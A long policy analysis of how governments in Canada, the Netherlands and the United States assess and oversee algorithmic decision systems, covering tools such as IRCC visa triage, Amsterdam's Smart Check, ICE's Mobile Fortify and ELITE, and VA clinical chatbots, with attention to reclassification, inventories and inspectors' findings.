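They also found that the directive set no deadline for publishing an assessment, and that departments had released some of them only after launch. For example, The Logic's *Bots in the bureaucracy* reported that the immigration department had been using a tool for applications from the spouses of Canadian residents since April 2021. The department published the assessment on 5 August, according to its answer to a parliamentary committee, IRCC's *CIMM* (2023). The pilot ran until October, according to Meurrens on Immigration's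 *Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Immigration*, so it was more than half over before applicants could read the assessment.

The government amended the directive in April 2023 and drafted further changes in November 2024. The table shows whether the later texts address the gaps that Bitar and colleagues found.

| Subject | Gap found in 2022 | 2023 text | 2024 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations to people refused something | No definition of a "meaningful explanation" | Must cover the system's role, data, criteria and output, and the main factors in the decision | Must also say how officers used the output |
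| Peer review | No duty to publish it and no deadline | Department publishes the review or a summary before launch | Reviewers must also examine the assessment |
| Release of the assessment | No deadline | Before launch | Before launch, after formal approval |

The 2023 amendments also extended the directive to services inside government (*Law at the Speed of AI*, 2026). Before then, software that shortlisted candidates for government jobs did not need an assessment. The Government of Canada's 2024 draft would require departments to send the Treasury Board a summary of how each system meets the rules, and the board's officials to publish an annual digest.

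These amendments let outsiders see more, and earlier, but a department can comply with all of them without changing its software. Evidence of a change would most likely appear in the department's reply to its peer reviewers. The Government of Canada's guide tells departments to write this reply, listing the changes they have made or explaining why they rejected a recommendation, but they only have to consider publishing it. Departments also choose their own reviewers, although the guide recommends picking people from outside the department and requires reviewers to disclose conflicts of interest.

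Two of the officials in charge, Benoit Deshaies and Dawn Hall, told Kaye that the assessments had improved over five years. IT staff had often filled in the early ones alone, but departments now bring in lawyers and experts on the relevant programme. Departments are probably more likely to find problems this way. Neither official gave an example of a system that a department had redesigned or dropped because of an assessment.

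### One visa assessment, read closely

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) has published more assessments than any other department. One covers the software that sorts visitor visa applications from abroad. According to IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department*, the software automatically approves the eligibility of routine applications, and an officer then checks whether the applicant is admissible and makes the final decision. Officers wrote some of the software's rules, and the department derived others from patterns in past applications.

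*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared this assessment and its peer review with Reddit discussions among applicants. It found that the official documents stressed transparency, procedural safeguards and limited impacts. The form encourages short answers because only nine of its 65 risk questions ask for a written explanation.

Applicants described harms that the assessment barely covers. One was the wait, since a delay of several months can make someone miss a wedding or a last visit to a parent even if the visa eventually arrives. Applicants also could not tell what the department was looking for, so they tried to guess by comparing their cases with strangers'. The procedure is formally the same for everyone, but applicants' experience of it depended strongly on their nationality.

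The Reddit posts cannot show that the software caused any of this. People with bad experiences are more likely to post, and applicants do not know how the software sorted them. Canadian visa decisions were also slow and hard to predict before the department automated anything.

Such software can still do harm, however, without refusing anyone. Suppose 100 people from each of two countries all deserve a visa. The software approves the eligibility of 60 from the first country and 20 from the second, and officers assess the rest. If officers wrongly refuse 10% of the people they assess, they refuse four from the first country and eight from the second. Officers made every refusal, but the second country had twice as many because the software left twice as many of its applicants for officers to assess. An assessor would find this problem by comparing approval rates by nationality, but would miss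 it by asking only whether the software can refuse people.

The Vancouver-area immigration lawyer William Tao got similar information from another assessment, of software that sorts work permit applications from young people abroad. The department had attached its analysis of how the tool might affect different groups. Tao and other lawyers had requested such analyses before, with little success. They learned from this one that travel history, country of origin and requests for medical exams affected how the software categorised applicants. Kaye reports that Tao called the disclosure "unheard of".

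Tao's clients can use this, because a lawyer who knows that travel history matters can document it more fully or ask a court whether the department was entitled to rely on it. But the most informative document was an attachment, not the questionnaire. Another of the department's forms, which covers work permits for people already in Canada, lists the respondent as "Various Stakeholders at IRCC" and gives no job title (IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023)), so a reader would not know whom to ask about an answer.

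Knowing about a system is also not enough to win a case against it. In 2024 the Federal Court held in *Luk v. Canada* that using algorithms to process applications is not in itself unfair. Tao (2025) argues in *Fair process* that courts have struggled to review automated immigration decisions at all, and that Parliament should write protections into immigration law so that officials get decisions right the first time.

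Chinook, one of the department's most disputed tools, is a spreadsheet-based program that condenses applications into summaries for officers. Most immigration lawyers first heard of it through an official's sworn statement in a lawsuit over a refused study permit, not through an impact assessment, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Lack of clarity on how immigration officials use automated tools*. IRCC says Chinook is not AI and makes no decisions. Even if the directive did apply to Chinook, its exemption for older systems could cover the program, which has been in use since 2018.

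### What a Dutch register entry leaves out

After the childcare benefits scandal, the Dutch government promoted two tools. The fundamental rights and algorithm impact assessment (FRAIA) is a long list of questions for officials to discuss before they adopt an algorithm. The algorithm register is a public website where agencies describe the algorithms they use. Agencies can mention an assessment in the register without publishing it.

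The Government of the Netherlands (2024) tested the FRAIA in a series of pilots and reported a need for more cooperation, particularly where several municipalities use the same algorithm. If each municipality assesses the same product alone, each has to find the same fault separately. The government also recommended clarifying how the FRAIA relates to the other assessments agencies already carry out.

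de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, examined one register entry in detail. It describes Avola, software that applies the legal rules on welfare to an applicant's data and advises a caseworker on whether the person qualifies. The city, which the researchers do not name, classed it as high risk. The researchers worked with eight people: four city staff, two from a municipal ombudsman and two from campaign groups.

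The Dutch entry emphasises that caseworkers make the final decision but does not describe the conditions in which they make it. One campaigner pointed out that caseworkers might be short of time, or might have to justify in writing every departure from the software's advice but not their acceptance of it. Similar pressures discouraged overrides in Poland's employment offices, and readers of the Dutch entry cannot tell whether human review works any better in the Netherlands.

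The entry's only information about the impact assessments is that the city had done them: "FRAIA: Yes; DPIA: Yes". (A DPIA is a data protection impact assessment.) The city then let the researchers read the FRAIA, which contained no evidence of rights violations. However, the city was not tracking errors, and the answer on error rates was that errors happen but are "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them.

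This is a serious omission in an assessment of welfare software. City politicians rely on these assessments to decide whether to approve a system, and an ombudsman who wanted to challenge Avola would have no figures to use. If officials also handle complaints one by one, as de Troya and colleagues think possible, nobody would notice that the same fault was affecting many people.

The researchers used documents and workshops to work out how Avola could fail, so their accounts describe possible failures rather than actual incidents. A city staff member attributed the sparse answers to a lack of expertise or resources. The software's supplier may also test it more carefully than the form suggests. Registers may still help inside government, since earlier research found that filling in an entry makes officials take stock of their algorithms and check for safeguards.

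### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam did much more than fill in forms when its welfare department wanted software to help decide which applications for income support to investigate for errors or fraud. In 2025 Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw published a detailed account of the project, based on the city's documents and data.

The city's software, Smart Check, scored applicants using 15 characteristics, such as assets and earlier benefit claims. Developers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. They chose a type of model that shows how much each characteristic adds to a person's score, and trained it on about 3,400 past investigations.

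Before using Smart Check on real applicants, the developers tested it for bias and found that it wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than those with it, even though nationality was not one of the model's inputs. They then reweighted the training data, counting some past cases more heavily than others to reduce the effect of skews in the data. In further tests on past cases, the gap largely disappeared.

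This is a rare documented case of officials changing a model because of a pre-launch check. The city also paid consultants to review the work and sought advice from its Participation Council, a group of welfare recipients and their advocates.

The council opposed the project because its members doubted that fraud was common enough to justify the software and objected to treating people who ask for help as suspects. Reweighting the data could not resolve that second objection, because people would still be wrongly suspected even if the errors fell equally on every group. The city listened to the council but went ahead with a pilot.

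From April 2023, Smart Check scored about 1,600 real applications over roughly three months, and the city compared its results with those of caseworkers. The city had hoped for fewer, better-targeted investigations. Smart Check flagged more people than caseworkers did and was no better at finding the applications that deserved a closer look. Its bias had also changed direction, and it now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. The city ended the project in November 2023, after spending about €500,000 on it.

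The reversal of the bias may partly be chance. If the model flagged a tenth of the applications, there were only about 160 flags across all groups, and a few dozen cases could create or erase a gap. But the earlier tests also relied on people whom caseworkers had chosen to investigate, while the live pilot covered everyone who applied. More data of the same kind would not have fixed this weakness, which is known as the selective labels problem and also makes bail algorithms hard to test.

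The pilot and the city's willingness to act on its results therefore prevented the harm. If Amsterdam had stopped at the pre-launch checks, it would have had a corrected model, a favourable bias test and good reason to launch. Following the council's advice would have prevented the same harm sooner and spared the applicants whom Smart Check wrongly flagged during the pilot, but the city was not obliged to follow it.

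It is hard to say how much harm the city avoided by stopping Smart Check. Caseworkers went back to choosing whom to investigate, and they also make mistakes and have biases. Smart Check would probably have caused more wrongful investigations than the caseworkers did, and the benefit of stopping it was the difference.

Amsterdam could stop using the software fairly easily because it had set out what the software should achieve, had compared its performance with that of caseworkers, and did not yet depend on it. The American exemption for small, short pilots makes sense if an agency uses the pilot to measure wrongful flags, as Amsterdam did, but very little sense if the agency measures only speed.

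### When organisations decide whether the rules apply to them

Amsterdam volunteered for scrutiny, but most assessment rules rely on organisations to declare that they have a system that needs assessing. Two American examples suggest that many will not do so.

A 2023 California law ordered the state's technology department to compile an inventory of high-risk automated decision systems in state government. The law covers software that assists or replaces human judgement in decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as those on housing, jobs, credit or criminal justice. The department asked nearly 200 state bodies, but the news organisation CalMatters revealed in 2025 that none had reported a high-risk system.

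That is difficult to believe because, as CalMatters pointed out, the state's prisons use scores that predict reoffending, and its unemployment agency had used software to score claims for fraud. During the pandemic, the agency stopped payments on about 1.1 million claims, roughly 600,000 of which later proved legitimate. The official in charge of the inventory told CalMatters that the department relied on agencies to report accurately.

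The agencies may have had legal arguments for their answers. Some may have thought a score was not high-risk if an official considered it alongside other evidence, although the law explicitly includes software that only assists. Whatever the reasons, the public has nothing to examine when the inventory has no entries.

The other example, New York City's Local Law 144, concerns private employers, not government agencies. The law, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers software that substantially helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. Employers must get an independent audit of the software for race and sex bias, publish a summary of the audit, and tell candidates they use the software.

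In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates. Fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit, but the rest did not necessarily break the law. Some do not use hiring software, and others may have decided that their software does not help "substantially" because a recruiter makes the final choice. The researchers called the result "null compliance" because an outsider cannot tell whether a missing audit is lawful.

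The city could have investigated, but it mostly waited for complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, reported that the responsible city department had received only two complaints in two years. Candidates can't easily complain about software they haven't been told about. The department had also checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

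Government agencies face different pressures from private employers, but they have a similar incentive not to declare their systems. Declaring a system brings work, cost and possible embarrassment, while staying silent carries little risk unless somebody checks. The 17 potential cases also show how much a second review can find without new powers or technology.

Neither example shows what happens after a good assessment. Even if New York's audits were excellent, the law might have little effect on hiring because so few employers publish them.

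### When assessments change decisions

Governments have assessed the effects of policies and building projects for much longer than they have assessed algorithms. The Scottish Government's *Impact assessment in governments*, a review of research on these older assessments, found that officials often do the minimum and that the assessments fall short of their aims. Studies of how the EU, Germany, Sweden and Britain assess new regulations found that officials tended to start late. In the Netherlands, officials tended to finish so late that there was little room to consider alternatives.

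An algorithm is hard to change late in a project. Once a department has signed a contract, trained its staff and announced the savings, an assessor who reports a serious flaw is asking colleagues to admit an expensive mistake. Canada requires the assessment to start in the design phase, which is at least meant to avoid this.

Privacy assessments are a useful comparison because American agencies have carried them out under the same law with very different results. *Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies* (Bamberger and Mulligan, 2008) compares two federal programmes that planned to put radio chips in travel documents, creating a risk that strangers could read the chips from a distance. The State Department gave privacy little attention in its early plans for electronic passports, and added protections after a public outcry. The Department of Homeland Security took privacy much more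 seriously in its programme for foreign visitors.

Bamberger and Mulligan attribute the difference largely to people. Homeland Security's privacy office had expertise, some independence and standing within the department, and the visitor programme had its own privacy officer. Comparing two programmes cannot prove this explanation, since they differed in other ways too, but it is consistent with research on environmental assessment. In *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984), the political scientist Serge Taylor found that environmental analysts inside American agencies gained influence partly because outsiders could take the agency to court over a poor assessment, which gave engineers a reason to listen to the analysts.

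By that standard, the algorithmic assessments in use today are weak. Canada's come closest to meeting it on publicity, but the department that wants the system writes the assessment and picks the reviewers. The Dutch city's officials lacked the time or skill to answer a basic question about errors. In *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, Young and Kneese (2025) describe a community-based assessment of a computer vision pilot in San José, California. They consider the most important question to be how organisations respond to the evidence an assessment produces. Canada's peer-review guide lets departments keep that response private.

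No study appears to have measured whether similar government systems do less harm with an impact assessment than without one. Canada's directive exempts most systems from before April 2020, so researchers might have made a rough comparison of how often officials had to correct decisions made with systems from before and after that date. But only five assessments had been published two years later, and newer systems may be better or worse for other reasons.

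A government could run a fairer test. Suppose it plans 40 systems for which the law does not require a full assessment. It could choose 20 at random and pay outside experts to assess them early in the design phase. A year after launch, auditors who do not know which systems were assessed would count the wrong decisions made with each of the 40. With so few systems, the test would detect only a large effect. It would also produce a list of every change that officials made because of an assessment, which no government currently publishes.

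## The United States federal minimum practices in inventories and inspectors' reports

US federal agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply the minimum practices to every high-impact use of AI or stop using it. Some withdrew tools around that date. Others filled in missing fields in their AI inventories, moved tools out of the high-impact category or published nothing. The public records show what agencies say they have done, but almost nothing about whether these actions reduced the number of people wrongly detained, refused or accused.

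### What agencies did at the deadline

*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, a survey of 28 agencies by the government technology news site FedScoop, found that some had met the requirements, some had reclassified their tools, and a few seemed to have missed the deadline.

| Agency | What it told FedScoop or posted in April |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in nine compliance fields for each of 90 deployed high-impact uses, and retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment |
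| Labor | Had paused or ended any use that fell short; lists one high-impact use, which removes personal details |
| NASA | Had safeguards in place for its one high-impact use, though its inventory showed monitoring and independent review unfinished |
| State | Retired one high-impact use; gave no information on appeals for the other two |
| Energy | Reclassified two deployed uses as not high-impact |
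| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified one use; had not met every requirement for its one deployed high-impact use |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce, Transportation | No reply and no updated inventory |

Veterans Affairs had one of the longest lists. In January it had classed 215 of its 367 AI uses as high-impact, according to Nextgov's *VA’s AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says* (2026). The 90 deployed uses include tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams, where missing a tumour could be fatal. But a completed inventory field may not include test results. In Homeland Security's inventory, for example, the field for pre-deployment testing contains an answer such as "Yes" or "In-progress", which does not show how often the tool is wrong.

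The four uses that Veterans Affairs withdrew are the best sign that the deadline affected what agencies did as well as what they wrote. Moving a tool back to pre-deployment keeps it away from patients until the department finishes its checks. It is unclear whether any of the four had harmed anyone, and withdrawing a useful tool can also leave patients worse off. Labor's claim is harder to assess because its previous inventory did not give risk levels, so an outsider cannot tell whether it stopped several dangerous tools or none.

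The two uses that the Department of Energy reclassified were versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The change may well be right, because staff can use a general office assistant without using it to make decisions about anyone's rights. But it also exempted both tools from all the minimum practices in the month those practices became compulsory, so the department had an obvious reason to favor reclassifying them.

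Agencies rarely used waivers, the official way to skip a practice. The only one that FedScoop describes was for a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which the Department of Energy did not class as high-impact. Agencies probably prefer to reclassify a tool as not high-impact, because that removes all the practices at once, whereas they must recertify a waiver every year and publish a summary of it.

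A partial government shutdown had limited Homeland Security's work for more than 50 days, which gave it an excuse for its silence. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told FedScoop that the shutdown did not justify missing a deadline everyone knew was coming. Agencies had also been working on similar practices since March 2024, under the previous administration's rules.

### Who decides that a tool is high-impact

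An agency's workload depended on how it had classified its own tools. High-impact uses made up 59% of the 2025 inventory at Veterans Affairs, 36% at Justice and 23% at Homeland Security. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact’* reports that they made up less than 1% at Health and Human Services, or two of nearly 450.

Some of this variation is natural, because a research agency makes fewer decisions about individuals than a hospital system does. The variation is harder to explain at the Department of Health and Human Services, because the Office of Management and Budget tells agencies to presume that AI with significant effects on health and safety is high-impact. The department had put four uses in the equivalent categories a year earlier, but it no longer classified any of them that way.

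One of the four helped staff work through a backlog of warnings about the safety of migrant children the department had released from its care. In 2024 the department said the software would recommend which warnings to handle first. A very similar entry in the 2025 inventory mentions only extracting information from the forms and checking that they are complete. The department concluded that this output was not a principal basis for any significant decision.

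The lower classification is reasonable if the department removed the ranking, but if it removed only the description, the risk is the same as before. The office received hundreds of these forms a day, so a child whose warning the software put near the bottom could wait a long time for help. The department did not answer FedScoop's questions, and the inventory alone does not show whether the ranking was removed.

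### How human review took tools out of the rules

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has used the "principal basis" test much more. In January 2026 it listed 51 active uses as high-impact, 108 as not high-impact and 46 as "presumed high-impact but determined not high-impact", according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). For most of the 46, DHS argued that the software only supported a decision that people made on other grounds.

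DHS used this argument before the current administration took office. In December 2024 it classed 39 uses as affecting rights or safety and exempted 27 others that the rules presumed did, according to a blog post by its then chief AI officer (Hysen (2024), in *AI at DHS*). It exempted 27 of 66 such uses (41%) in 2024 and 46 of 97 (47%) in January 2026.

Hysen's main example was the surveillance towers along the border. Their software scans for people, animals and vehicles, and alerts Border Patrol agents when it detects a possible person. An agent looks at the image before anyone responds. Hysen concluded that the software was not a principal basis for a decision affecting anyone's rights. He would have decided otherwise if the software had predicted who was a smuggler or sent out agents automatically.

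Human review suits this case because the agent sees the same picture as the software, can usually tell a person from a cow, and loses little by dismissing a false alarm. Hysen told Customs and Border Protection (CBP) to apply the minimum practices to the towers anyway, because of public interest in them.

DHS still exempted the towers in its July 2026 update, saying that the software only points out things it has learned to recognise. Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, objects that agents cannot watch the whole border, so the alerts determine where armed officers go. An agent can correct a false alert but cannot review an image that the software never flagged. Froude works for Democracy Forward, a legal group that has used records requests to investigate DHS surveillance. Froude overstates the case in writing that the department has declined to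 class its immigration enforcement tools as high-impact, since it has classed several that way.

The towers may also collect more data than the alerts require. The Marshall Project (2026) reports that civil liberties groups worry about the towers' high-resolution images, which the government could analyse later. Reviewing each alert does not address that risk, though an impact assessment could.

The test's wording partly supports DHS's critics. An early critique, Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow*, points out that "a principal basis" need only be an important factor in a decision, not the main one. On that reading, an alert that starts a search could qualify even though an agent then looks at the picture.

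### ELITE and the address on the warrant

ELITE, a tool made by the technology company Palantir, is a harder case. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has used it since June 2025. It uses language models to extract people's addresses from documents such as warrants and criminal records and put them in a standard format. Officers then decide which of the resulting leads to act on.

DHS argues in the tool's inventory entry, *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, that the AI produces only address data, that officers validate it, and that they base enforcement decisions on a full investigation. If an officer checks every address against the original warrant, the software mostly saves typing. The reason for seeking the person also comes from the case file, not from a prediction about who is dangerous.

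But addresses determine which homes agents visit. 404 Media's *‘ELITE’* reports, from internal ICE material and an official's testimony, that the tool maps potential deportation targets and gives a confidence score for each person's current address. ICE uses the map to find places where many people it might detain could be living. The Office of Management and Budget's test covers "actions" as well as decisions, and a visit by armed officers to the wrong family is an action with a significant effect.

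Suppose the software reads 1,000 addresses and gets 30 wrong. If officers check the original documents for half of the leads, they will find about 15 of the mistakes, and agents could still visit up to 15 wrong homes. If the software copied an address correctly but the person moved out three years ago, comparing it with the warrant won't reveal the problem, and the officer will need newer information from another source. In its entry, DHS promises "additional verification steps" but doesn't give the share of leads that officers reject.

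DHS has not applied its reasoning consistently. In 2024 it classed the Hurricane Score, which ICE used to predict who would abscond, as affecting rights because it was one of many factors that informed officers' decisions. In DHS's *Open Source and Social Media Analysis*, CBP describes a tool whose findings officers check manually and never use as the sole basis for action, yet DHS classes it as high-impact. DHS could answer that those two tools assess risk while ELITE only extracts facts. That would be a better argument than pointing to a human reviewer, since all three tools have one.

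The practices designed to protect people's rights also do not cover the risk classification tool that ICE uses in detention decisions, even though they cover a translation app. This time the reason is that Hysen determined the tool is not AI, because it only follows rules written by people. This is the tool that ICE made harsher in 2017, with little resistance from its officers. Hysen noted that it remains subject to the department's other oversight.

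### Mobile Fortify

Mobile Fortify is a better test of the practices because DHS did classify it as high-impact. ICE agents use the phone app to photograph a person's face, fingerprints or identity documents. The app sends the images to CBP, whose systems compare them with government records and return possible matches, including names and other personal details.

ICE began using the Mobile Fortify app on 20 May 2025. DHS's January 2026 inventory entry, *Mobile Fortify*, still listed pre-deployment testing as in progress, along with the impact assessment, independent review, monitoring, staff training, fail-safe and appeal process. The agency said it would identify the app's potential impacts during the impact assessment. The April 2025 memorandum gave agencies a year to comply, so ICE was not yet in breach, but agents had been using the app on people before anyone finished the checks meant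 to come first.

Responsibility for testing was also divided. ICE reported that it did not own, train, test or evaluate the matching software, and referred readers to CBP. But ICE's agents decide where and how to take the photos. Software that works well on clear, posed photos may do much worse on a dark photo of someone turning away, so CBP's testing would help only if it reproduced the conditions in which ICE uses the app.

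American privacy law has its own form of impact assessment, but ICE did not complete one specifically for Mobile Fortify. According to a coalition letter published by EPIC (2025), a privacy group, officials accepted that the app needed an assessment but decided that "existing privacy documentation is sufficient". One of the documents they relied on covers an enforcement database, and an assessment of how ICE stores records is unlikely to cover much of what happens when the app gives an agent on the street the wrong name.

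ICE used the app widely while this work was unfinished. In *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push*, Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed (2026) describe the app's role in an enforcement campaign in and around Minneapolis in early 2026. Agents did not know people's immigration status when they first met them, so they collected information from citizens too. The city's estimate of 4,000 arrests covers the whole campaign, not only arrests that followed a face search.

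DHS published no update at the April deadline. In July it posted one, dated 12 June, that filled in most of the missing fields for its high-impact tools. Mobile Fortify was still in use. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) quotes the new answer on monitoring for harm to privacy and civil rights: "Yes, sufficient monitoring protocols have been established." The entry gave no monitoring results and no error rate.

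ICE may have finished the required work by 3 April and taken months to publish it, or it may have kept using a tool it should have switched off. The inventory does not show which happened, or what ICE changed to move its answer from "In-progress" to "Yes". If the impact assessment had led ICE to stop photographing bystanders, for example, that would be much stronger evidence of reduced harm than the new answer.

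Even a low error rate could affect many people. If agents scanned 10,000 people who were not in the records and the software wrongly matched 0.5% of them, 50 people would have to explain someone else's immigration history. Agents can detain people on the spot, so an appeal process would help only afterwards. As of December 2024, DHS policy barred officers from using a face match as the sole basis for enforcement. American police have a similar rule, but many have broken it or satisfied it with weak evidence.

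ICE could measure the app's errors by recording each match and comparing it with the identity that officers later establish from documents or a full set of fingerprints. It could also count how often agents rejected a wrong match before detaining anyone, which would give a catch rate. This check would miss some people whom agents released quickly but would still be more informative than any field in the inventory.

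### What changed in July

FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) compared the July update with the January version. DHS changed several tools' classification or status, often without explaining why.

| Tool | Change | Reason DHS gave |
|---|---|---|
| CBP's mobile identity service for travellers | No longer high-impact; safeguard answers deleted | None |
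| Consular database search, used in checks on visa applications | No longer high-impact | Works as an advanced search, not a principal basis for decisions |
| Answer Engine, an airport security agency's screening tool | Now high-impact | None |
| ICE's licence plate reader | From deployed to pilot; safeguard answers deleted | None |
| Hurricane Score | Retired | None reported |
| ICE's résumé screening tool | Retired | None reported |

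The licence plate reader shows how relabelling a tool as a pilot can exempt it from the minimum practices, which do not apply to small, short pilots. ICE had used the reader since September 2025. MeriTalk reported that in January the agency was still working on its impact assessment and staff training, and had no fail-safe to limit serious harm. If ICE really cut the tool back to a small trial, fewer drivers were exposed to its mistakes, but if it changed only the label, drivers lost the promised safeguards without any reduction in their exposure.

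DHS also disclosed that it had been using a translation tool for immigration interviews since June 2025, although it had listed the tool as not yet deployed. A mistranslated answer can damage someone's case, and for about a year lawyers who checked the public inventory would have seen no reason to look for one. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, nevertheless praised the new entry for naming the vendor, the risks and the measures taken against them.

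Reclassification can also add safeguards, as it did for Answer Engine. DHS still marked the tool's appeal process as not applicable, although Bowman warned that a mistake could stop someone from travelling or lead to their detention.

### Did the practices end the Hurricane Score?

ICE had used the Hurricane Score since February 2019 on people it monitored in the community while their immigration cases were pending. The model was trained on closed cases and rated each person from 1 to 5, with 5 the highest risk of absconding. Officers could consider the rating when deciding how closely to monitor someone.

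The minimum practices changed how ICE tested this tool. While checking it against the 2024 rules, Hysen's team found that ICE was not testing it sufficiently for bias. The team and ICE then compared past scores with who had absconded, and found that accuracy did not vary meaningfully by age, gender or country of origin. ICE agreed to keep running the test. This is one of the few documented cases of the practices changing what an agency did, but the change came more than five years after the tool's launch and did not alter anyone's score.

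The bias test was also less conclusive than it sounds. A high score could lead officers to monitor someone more closely, which may stop that person from absconding and make a correct warning look like a false alarm. Accuracy could also be equal across groups but low, and Hysen's post does not give the overall rate.

By January 2026 the score looked largely compliant. In DHS's *Hurricane Score*, ICE reported that it had completed the testing, impact assessment, independent review, monitoring and training. It marked the fail-safe as not applicable and said that law, operational limits or government guidance ruled out an appeal. The April deadline therefore doesn't obviously explain why the score was retired. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings guessed that the score had not helped ICE as intended. If ICE's monitoring revealed that, the practices may have contributed to the retirement, but DHS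 did not respond to FedScoop's request for comment.

The deadline is a more plausible explanation for the résumé screening tool. ICE began using it in January 2026 to score job applicants with OpenAI's GPT-4, which was already an old model. ICE had not finished the testing, impact assessment, independent review or monitoring plan, and had about three months to complete them or stop using the tool.

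Bad publicity is another possible cause. Gizmodo describes an NBC News report that an ICE hiring tool had treated anyone with the word "officer" in their résumé as an experienced law enforcement officer, and so had sent some recruits, such as former compliance officers, to a shorter training course. FedScoop could not establish whether this was the same tool. The mistakes probably came from an earlier one, because NBC reported in January that ICE had already sent recruits to its offices without proper training.

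Earlier retirements are just as hard to interpret. Tech Policy Press reports that DHS shut down several AI programmes by the end of 2024, including one that looked for signs of fraud in asylum applications. DHS may have dropped them to avoid documenting them by the previous administration's deadline of 1 December 2024, or because they were expensive or didn't work. Ending a tool also reduces harm only if officers make better decisions without it.

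### Chatbots in veterans' hospitals

Inspectors general can check agencies' use of AI beyond what the inventories report, and their findings at Veterans Affairs qualify the department's good record at the deadline. The department gave staff two general chatbots, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, that they could use with patients' information. Clinicians used them to draft notes and summarise patients' care, but the department did not class either chatbot as high-impact, according to the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026).

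The department did classify another tool, which listens to appointments and drafts the notes, as high-impact. That tool therefore needed testing before launch and human oversight, while a chatbot doing similar work did not. Department leaders compared the chatbots to search engines and stressed that users were responsible for what they did with the output. An official told Nextgov that clinicians used AI only as a support tool and that staff always made care decisions.

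DHS used the same reasoning for ELITE, and it has the same weakness here. If a chatbot summarises a long medical record and leaves out a penicillin allergy, the doctor who signs the summary may not notice, because spotting the omission means rereading the record that the summary was meant to replace. Another doctor who later relies on the signed summary has even less reason to doubt it.

The inspectors found that the department had no way to label or trace notes written with AI. If several patients suffered from the same kind of omission, it would be hard to discover that a chatbot had caused it. The lack of tracing also limited the inspectors, who identified a risk to patients but did not estimate how many notes were wrong or how many people had been harmed. Of 135 prompts that staff had shared with one another, 79 were clinical, which shows that staff used the chatbots for care but not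 how often they did so.

The review did lead to changes. After the inspectors sent a preliminary warning in January 2026, the department improved contact between its AI teams and its patient safety centre, and began working on a way to report safety problems involving AI. In June it agreed to evaluate the chatbots as high-impact AI. If it does so and also labels AI-written notes, it will be able to count mistakes it cannot now detect.

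The chatbots also show that a tool's type is not enough to judge its risk. The Department of Energy may have been right to treat Copilot as an office assistant at a laboratory, but a similar product in a hospital can affect a patient's treatment.

### A fraud pilot missing from the list

The Small Business Administration was one of the agencies that reported no high-impact AI at the April deadline. It published no AI inventories from 2021 to 2024, according to MeriTalk. Its first inventory appeared in March 2026 and listed seven uses, all in early development.

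In September 2026 the Small Business Administration's inspector general reported that the agency's AI inventory had left out a pilot to detect fraud in pandemic loans. The inspectors believed the pilot was high-impact. Managers told them it was not, "even though the model would be potentially flagging loans as fraudulent" (quoted in Bracken, 2026, *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*). Fraud detection is on the budget office's list of presumed high-impact uses.

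The managers might reasonably have argued that the model only suggests where to look, provided investigators examine every flag thoroughly before contacting a business. They might also have argued that the pilot was small enough to qualify for the exemption. But the agency was poorly placed to make either argument because it had no process for identifying high-impact uses and had not convened its AI governance board. The inspectors showed that the agency lacked the safeguards meant to catch a wrongful accusation, though they did not report that the model had led to one.

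The agency accepted all six of the inspectors' recommendations, including one to improve its process for identifying high-impact uses. Without the inspection, its entry in a compliance survey would have looked much like that of an agency with nothing to report, as California's empty inventory did.

### What auditors checked at Homeland Security

The DHS inspector general reported in early 2025 that the department had made progress, such as by appointing a chief AI officer, but identified 20 areas for improvement. One was that staff were unclear about when an AI tool needed a privacy compliance review, according to Nextgov's *DHS must do more to appropriately govern AI, watchdog finds*. DHS agreed with the findings.

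The inspectors also found that DHS had initially left 66 uses out of its mandatory reporting. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) notes that these included a face recognition system at ICE. That system was not Mobile Fortify, which ICE launched a few months later. When a tool is missing from the list, outsiders have no classification to dispute and no safeguards to ask about.

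The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, had already recommended that DHS check the accuracy of its inventory entries. In February 2026 it found that the new DHS inventory contained the required information, according to EconoTimes. The finding did not cover whether the tools were accurate or what effects they had. An entry can have an answer in every field and still leave a reader unable to judge the risk, so the finding is compatible with the complaint by Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026), in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, that DHS and ICE do not meet even the current administration's minimal standards of transparency.

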